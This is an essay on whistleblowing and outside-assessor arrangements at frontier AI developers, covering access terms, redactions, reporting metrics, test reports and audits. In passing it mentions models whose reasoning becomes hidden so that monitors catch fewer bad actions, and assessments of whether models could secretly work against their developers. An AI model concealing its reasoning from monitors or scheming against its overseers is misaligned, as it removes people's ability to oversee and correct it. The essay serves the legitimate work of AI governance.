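The third row will cause the most trouble, because a design can be both a trade secret and the danger an employee wants to report. Anthropic excludes model architectures from what its staff may share with METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. An Anthropic researcher who thought a new architecture would make models impossible to monitor might therefore be unable to explain her concern to the outsiders best placed to judge it.

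An employee could often describe a change's effect on safety without describing the design behind it. For example, she could say, "The next model will write down much less of its reasoning, and our monitor catches fewer bad actions as a result." This reveals little about how to build the model, and an assessor could test the claim by running the monitor. If design details are necessary, the company could show them on its own premises to one outside specialist, who would report only a conclusion. Apollo Research, an evaluation group that began as a non-profit and is one of OpenAI's assessors, argues more generally that a third party can lend credibility to a company's safety claims by reviewing sensitive material and publishing only its conclusions.

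#### Contacts, tools and phones

The company should approve each outside contact by name and for a specific task. A rule that staff may talk to METR leaves unclear whether they may talk to a contractor METR hired last week, or whether an employee with permission to discuss a policy proposal with him may also discuss incident logs. Staff could check both on a shared list of names, subjects and end dates.

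The list should also name the permitted messaging tools. Korbak told the Journal that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But they also destroy evidence, so a company can't check what an employee sent and she can't prove that she sent nothing secret. For work with assessors, the company could provide an encrypted tool that keeps messages, and only an independent reviewer would have access to them during a dispute. Employees should still be free to use any tool to contact a lawyer or an authority.

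A company also needs a rule for personal phones, because an employee's phone may contain messages to a lawyer, a regulator or a whistleblowing organisation. California generally forbids employers from demanding access to personal messages, but lets them ask for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A careful policy would require a written request that specifies the contact and the dates. Someone outside the security team would search the phone and remove any protected communications before investigators saw the rest. The employee should have time to call a lawyer, and the policy should state what happens if she refuses.

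#### A way to ask first

An employee who is unsure whether she may share something should be able to ask one office and get a written answer the same day. The office would keep the exact document it approved. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised his discussion with Greenblatt and that he removed sensitive details before sharing the proposal. With that record, a reviewer could compare what he sent with what OpenAI approved.

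Such an office can block outside contact by never answering. An employee should therefore be free to send safety evidence to an approved assessor if she hears nothing within one working day. She should still need explicit permission to share a secret design.

A company can issue a single dated page of rules on the first morning of an investigation and correct it as the work goes on, even if the event has no precedent, like the Hugging Face investigation, and executives could not have written rules for it in advance. Until that page exists, an employee who follows her manager's instructions should not be disciplined if someone later decides the manager was wrong. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and under this rule, staff would know when they can rely on that.

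#### Reasons and review

A company can give written reasons without repeating the secret. It could write, "On March 3 you sent a document about an unreleased model to someone not approved to receive it." The employee can then answer that the document was public, that she had approval or that she never sent it. If the company tells her only that she has lost its trust, she has no specific claim to dispute.

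An independent reviewer could read the confidential evidence without publishing any of it. The reviewer who approves dismissals after a report could also do this job, provided the rule covers staff who work with assessors even if they have never used the reporting channel. The reviewer should ask both whether an employee broke a rule and how the company treated others who did the same thing. If half the team used Signal and the company dismissed only the outspoken members, the breach doesn't explain the dismissals, though it may if the others stopped after a warning and the dismissed employees carried on.

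These rules would have reduced the dispute about October to a few facts that someone could check. They would not have settled every question, because categories for what employees may share outside the company have little to do with an executive's inbox, and no document can prove a manager's motive.

### The access terms since October

On September 12, Sam Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. Anthropic had made a similar commitment, and on October 15 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work.

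Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

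A right to redact can remove much of the evidence behind a report's conclusions. In an early example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a right that sounds broader than the terms it announced in October. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

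OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16:

| Assessor | Task | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
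| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | The announced access covers models and records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Nothing on internal-only models; the board's safety committee gets the full findings |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings as the work progresses |

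Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Huo that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to talk to staff OpenAI hasn't approved.

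Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support the objection. Apollo accepts that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI more reason to agree.

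### Whether an assessor can receive reports

An embedded assessor would have advantages as a recipient of safety concerns. She understands the technology, and the company doesn't employ her. She already requests records of many tests, so one more request wouldn't identify the employee who suggested it.

An outside investigator may also need an employee's help. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to read it. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis often missed key details or was wrong. An employee who knew which logs to open could have saved such a team days of work.

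Under OpenAI's current terms, however, an employee can't safely use an assessor this way. Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list tells an Apollo researcher that she is worried about a test. Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can discuss the substance, so OpenAI may learn that she has a concern before Apollo knows what it is, and if she says nothing more, she has exposed herself for no benefit.

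Apollo may be unable to publish what even an approved employee tells it. Under the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, Apollo can't publish information from staff discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since an employee may be mistaken and a published report would lend authority to her mistake. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But if only two people heard a manager order someone to skip a test, Apollo may never be able to publish what they heard.

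Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so an employee with evidence of a breach would be taking it to an assessor whose contract doesn't cover it. The assessor's work may also have ended by the time she needs help. Transluce's pilot begins in early December and lasts six weeks, while retaliation can come at the next annual review.

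Assessors depend on the company too, even if, like Transluce, they accept no money from it. OpenAI chose its assessors and will decide whether to invite them back. An assessor who took up an employee's complaint against a senior executive might lose access to the company's models. A company might also grant less access if it thought its assessors were handling employees' complaints, and some assessors may not want that role.

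METR's position at Anthropic is more promising. Its staff work in the building and have broad access, and Anthropic has told employees to share information with them. The day before the arrangement became public, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic does not appear to have promised that the names of employees who bring concerns to METR will be kept from management. Until it does, employees would be wise to ask METR what it must pass on before they give it any details.

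An assessor could serve as an additional recipient for safety concerns, alongside the company's own channel, if the contract included these terms:

1. Any employee or contractor may speak to the assessor privately, and the assessor will not reveal her name without her consent.
2. The company will protect her from retaliation as if she had used its own channel.
3. The assessor may look into possible breaches of the safety framework, even outside her main task.
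4. She may take an unresolved concern straight to the independent directors.
5. When she leaves, a named successor takes over any open concerns and the checks for retaliation.

OpenAI has already granted part of the fourth term. It lets Transluce take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's reporting policy doesn't offer its own employees that option.

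The second term is essential because the law gives little protection to reports made to an assessor. SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't clearly include assessors. In the EU, a company could formally designate the assessor as an operator of its internal channel, and the Directive's rules would then apply. A Californian employee would depend on the contract for protection, and should also send the same concern to a recipient named in the statute.

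## Checking that the procedure works

If staff filed four safety reports last year, a director can't tell from that number whether little went wrong or people were afraid to report. The written policy doesn't help, because it contains only the company's promises. The director can read the case files, and employees know from experience whether reports get answered, but outsiders have only what the company chooses to publish.

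### What the companies have published

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which now has more than 35 signatories. On its campaign page, AIWI sorts AI developers into three levels of openness:

- Level 0: the company discloses that it has a policy, perhaps with a contact address and a general ban on retaliation.
- Level 1: the company publishes the policy itself, including whom it protects, how investigations work, the deadlines and any right of appeal.
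- Level 2: the company publishes results, such as how many reports it received, what it did about them and how many people complained of retaliation.

These levels measure openness and not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that showed widespread retaliation.

The other main source is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine developers using public evidence and a survey of the companies. The table combines both sources and shows the latest known positions as of December 2026. Apart from the two published policies, the evidence dates from June 2026 or earlier, so a company may have published more since.

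| Company | What outsiders can read | Full policy public? | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its general policy of January 2026 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Its policy on breaches of the RSP | Only that part | No |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and bans retaliation | No | No |
| Meta | A code of conduct that mentions an unpublished whistleblower policy, and a public link to the hotline | No | No |
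| xAI | A statement that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | No | No |
| Mistral | Confirmation that a policy exists | No | No |

In late June 2026, AIWI's table still showed Anthropic as "No" at Level 1, six months after AIWI welcomed Anthropic's partial publication. The table may have been out of date, or AIWI may have been waiting for Anthropic to publish its policies on other misconduct.

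Google DeepMind would dispute its row, because in November 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public policy. It linked to Google's code of conduct and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The institute concluded that DeepMind had no public policy. DeepMind also gave the strongest possible answer on deadlines. It said that it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that the employee may go to leadership or to outsiders if it misses a deadline. That is a firmer promise than OpenAI or Anthropic has published, but without a public policy, nobody outside Google can check it.

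### Reasons for keeping a policy private

Companies have given few reasons for not publishing their policies. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy "only applies to xAI employees". That doesn't justify withholding it from others, including people considering a job there. In November, Anthropic said it expected to share more soon, and it published its policy the following month. The Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not explained their decisions by then. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

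The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, on the grounds that such laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did publicly support SB 53. Whether or not that argument holds against a law, it is a weak argument against publishing a policy, which contains procedures and promises. A more plausible worry is that critics and opposing lawyers will quote a published policy whenever the company breaks it. This is a real drawback for the company, but it is also much of the reason for publishing.

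A survey is a weak substitute for the policy document, as xAI's answers show. In July 2025, the company said that management had to approve an investigation and that its policy didn't provide for anonymous reports. In November, it said that investigators could act independently, even against senior managers, and that staff could report anonymously. But in July it had named five forms of retaliation that its policy explicitly prohibited, and in November it named none. The company may have rewritten the policy, or a different person may have filled in the form. xAI did not respond to the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

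A company with a good policy can still have a bad record. The 2026 index rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Transformer described how Facebook used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. She wasn't an AI researcher, but Meta's AI researchers presumably noticed how the company treated her.

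The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies a score of zero on whether they monitor for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation. OpenAI has since added a single optional check, which would still fall well short of that standard.

### Numbers that can mislead

Companies outside AI commonly publish statistics about their whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so, usually in the annual report. Among AI developers, Anthropic has come closest, by informally sharing some information about the use of its whistleblowing system in a review with METR.

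The table lists the measures a company could track. The benchmarks are medians from NAVEX's 2025 data, which come mostly from other industries.

| Measure | Benchmark, where available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 a year | A low figure may reflect few problems or much fear |
| Share made anonymously | 55% | A fall may mean that people trust the company, or that frightened people have stopped reporting |
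| Share substantiated | Half of named reports, a third of anonymous ones | Investigators can raise it by turning away doubtful reports |
| Time to close | 28 days | The quickest way to close a case is to dismiss it |
| Awareness of the channel | – | People may know about it and distrust it |
| Satisfaction of reporting persons | – | Those who had the worst experience may have left or may not answer |
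| Appeals | – | People may accept the outcomes, or not know that they can appeal |
| What became of reporting persons | – | Someone who kept her job may have lost her projects |

The substantiation rate is a better measure for fraud reports than for safety reports. Suppose an engineer reports that a test for weapons risks used an old version of the model, and the company repeats the test on the current version and gets the same result. She was right about the version, but an investigator might record her concern as unsubstantiated because the model was no more dangerous than the company had thought. The company should want many more reports like hers. For safety reports, a more useful figure is the share that led to either a change or a written explanation of why the company made none.

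The time taken to close a case can also be misleading. A case closed in three days looks fast, even if the report was about a model launch that happened on the second day. The company should also count how many reports it answered before the date the reporting person said would be too late.

These measures become less reliable once someone's bonus depends on them. A compliance manager can meet a target of a 20-day average by closing difficult cases early, or a target of fewer reports by making the form harder to find. Directors should read the figures alongside a few complete case files they have chosen themselves.

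### Whether more reports are a good sign

The largest study on this question, from George Washington University in 2020, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and the amounts at stake tended to be smaller.

This result is surprising because if reports simply tracked wrongdoing, the companies with the most reports should have been in the most trouble. It fits Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital units had higher rates of detected errors. But the researchers could only observe how many reports each company received. Competent managers may both encourage staff to speak up and break fewer laws. If so, a company with bad managers wouldn't reduce its fines just by collecting more reports.

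The study is also only indirectly relevant to AI safety. Fines and lawsuits reflect harm that a regulator or plaintiff has noticed, and a developer can run a dangerous model for months without attracting either. I think the study justifies treating a very low number of reports as a reason for concern, but not setting a higher number as a target.

AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, a supplier of hotline software. A third of the companies that had lost money through misconduct said they uncovered over 80% of the loss through their whistleblowing channels. Companies can't count losses they never discovered, so the true share of losses uncovered this way is probably lower.

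### Asking the staff

A report count lacks a denominator, the number of people who had something to report. An anonymous staff survey can estimate it by asking:

1. Do you know how to report a safety concern?
2. In the past year, did you have a serious concern that ordinary discussion didn't resolve?
3. If so, did you report it, and to whom?
4. If you didn't report it, why not?
5. If you did, how did your work change afterwards?

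The number of reports a company receives doesn't show what share of employees with serious concerns reported them. Suppose two companies each survey 1,000 employees, and four at each company have filed a report. If five employees at the first company had a serious unresolved concern, it heard from 80% of them, whereas if 100 employees at the second had one, it heard from only 4%.

The fifth question should mention lost projects and reduced access to models as well as dismissal. One insider told AIWI that using an official channel would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

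Frightened employees may not answer a survey either. If only a third of the staff respond, the company can't assume the rest would have given the same answers. It can encourage more people to respond by having an outside firm collect the responses and by withholding results for any group small enough to reveal who said what. It should also publish the results to staff, including the bad ones, since people who never hear what a survey found have little reason to fill in the next one.

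### Test reports

A company can test its reporting channel by submitting an invented report. The test would reveal most of the failures described in earlier sections, such as a broken link, an unread inbox or a report that goes to the manager it concerns, before an employee had risked anything.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to checking its own system. Its December 2025 policy promised to verify compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews", a commitment broad enough to include testing the hotline. AIWI called this promising but had no details of what Anthropic would measure. A company with the same commitment could run a test as follows:

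1. An outside auditor invents a fault in a fictitious test run, so that no real employee comes under suspicion. Only she and one independent director know about it.
2. She submits the report anonymously at an awkward time, such as 6 p.m. on a Friday, and states that the launch is on Monday.
3. She records when a qualified person reads it, whether the questions make sense and who else learns of it.
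4. She reveals the test before anyone delays a real launch.

One successful test is weak evidence that the procedure works. If a channel mishandles one report in five at random, three tests have a 49% chance of exposing the fault, and ten tests have an 89% chance. The auditor should spread the tests over the year and vary their subject, because investigators will soon recognise test reports that follow a pattern.

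Anonymity can also be tested. A volunteer files a report in the usual way, and a security specialist tries to identify the volunteer from the company's logs. If the specialist succeeds, the company has found a weakness without exposing a real whistleblower.

Invented reports can't test for retaliation, because their author has no manager and no job to lose. They also won't show whether the company would act on a true report that embarrassed its chief executive.

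### External audits

An auditor can examine how the company handled real reports. The auditor, rather than the company, should choose the files, and should read every case that involved a senior executive. For each file, the auditor compares the date of the report with the dates of the reply and of any launch, and checks whether anyone with a conflict of interest took part in handling the report. If the person who made the report agrees to talk, the auditor also asks them whether the file matches what happened.

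The auditor also needs to look for reports that never reached the log. Otherwise, a company could pass the audit even if it lost half its reports before anyone recorded them. She could ask managers which concerns they received directly, or search safety discussions for messages that asked for a formal answer.

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor who wants the contract again may soften her findings. It would be better for the independent directors to appoint her for several years and receive her report directly. She should publish her conclusions and list any files the company refused to show her. Koch notes that the White House accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator. A company that signed the accord could have that person or firm review its reporting procedure as well. AIWI offers to help companies find auditors for free.

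Between audits, the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires for directors could include the measures in the table above. These reports can include details that would identify people if the company published them. If only three people reported safety concerns in a quarter, colleagues might guess who they were from a public summary. The company could therefore publish yearly totals and give the directors the individual cases.

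### Counting departures

The most worrying finding for a company would be that people who file reports tend to leave. To interpret it, the company has to know how many of them would have left anyway.

Suppose 10% of a company's staff leave each year, but of 40 people who filed named reports, eight left within a year rather than the expected four. If reporting made no difference and each person had an independent 10% chance of leaving, eight or more would leave about 4% of the time. That is unusual enough to justify an investigation.

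At a smaller company, ten people filed reports and two left. This is also twice the expected number, but it is much weaker evidence. The chance that none of the ten would leave is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that exactly one would leave is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Two or more departures would therefore occur by chance about 26% of the time.

The small company is also unlikely to detect real retaliation this way. With ten reporting persons, it would need four departures for the result to fall below the conventional 5% threshold. If retaliation doubled each person's risk of leaving to 20%, four or more would leave in only about 12% of years. With 40 reporting persons, the company would need eight departures and would detect the same doubling only about 56% of the time.

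Few AI developers will have 40 cases to count. At NAVEX's median rates, a company with 3,000 staff would receive about 22 named reports a year, most of them not about safety. The company could combine several years of reports, but the people who retaliated may have done it again by then.

A 4% result doesn't mean a 96% chance of retaliation. People who report problems may already be unhappy and planning to leave, and one reorganisation can remove several members of the same team, so their departures aren't independent. The company should compare reporting persons with colleagues of similar seniority in similar jobs. A normal departure rate isn't reassuring on its own either, since an employee with valuable unvested equity may put up with a great deal before resigning.

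### Reviewing each case

A company with only ten cases can review each one individually. An outside reviewer would find out who knew about each report and compare how the company treated the person who made it with how it treated colleagues who hadn't reported anything. If that person has left, the reviewer should try to interview her. A single message in which a manager complains about what she reported may be better evidence of retaliation than several years of departure statistics.

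Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a case that needs this treatment. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. They argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, but an outsider can't rule out OpenAI's explanation.

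A reviewer with access to the file could check when the male employee's discrimination complaint arrived, whether the people who decided to dismiss the executive knew about her objections, and what happened to others who faced similar accusations. None of this would require making the complaint public. Statistics from the Integrity Line would include the executive only if she had filed a report there, so the review should cover everyone who lost their job after raising a safety concern in writing, whichever channel they used.

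Reviewers can be wrong. A manager's dated criticism may look honest even though he wrote it to prepare for a dismissal, and a reviewer who knows that someone reported a danger may see retaliation in an ordinary transfer. Two reviewers could read the most disputed files separately and explain any disagreement to the independent directors. Reviewers should be able to find that there was retaliation, that there was none, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. If they keep finding too little evidence, the company probably isn't recording its reasons for personnel decisions well enough, and the directors can require better records.
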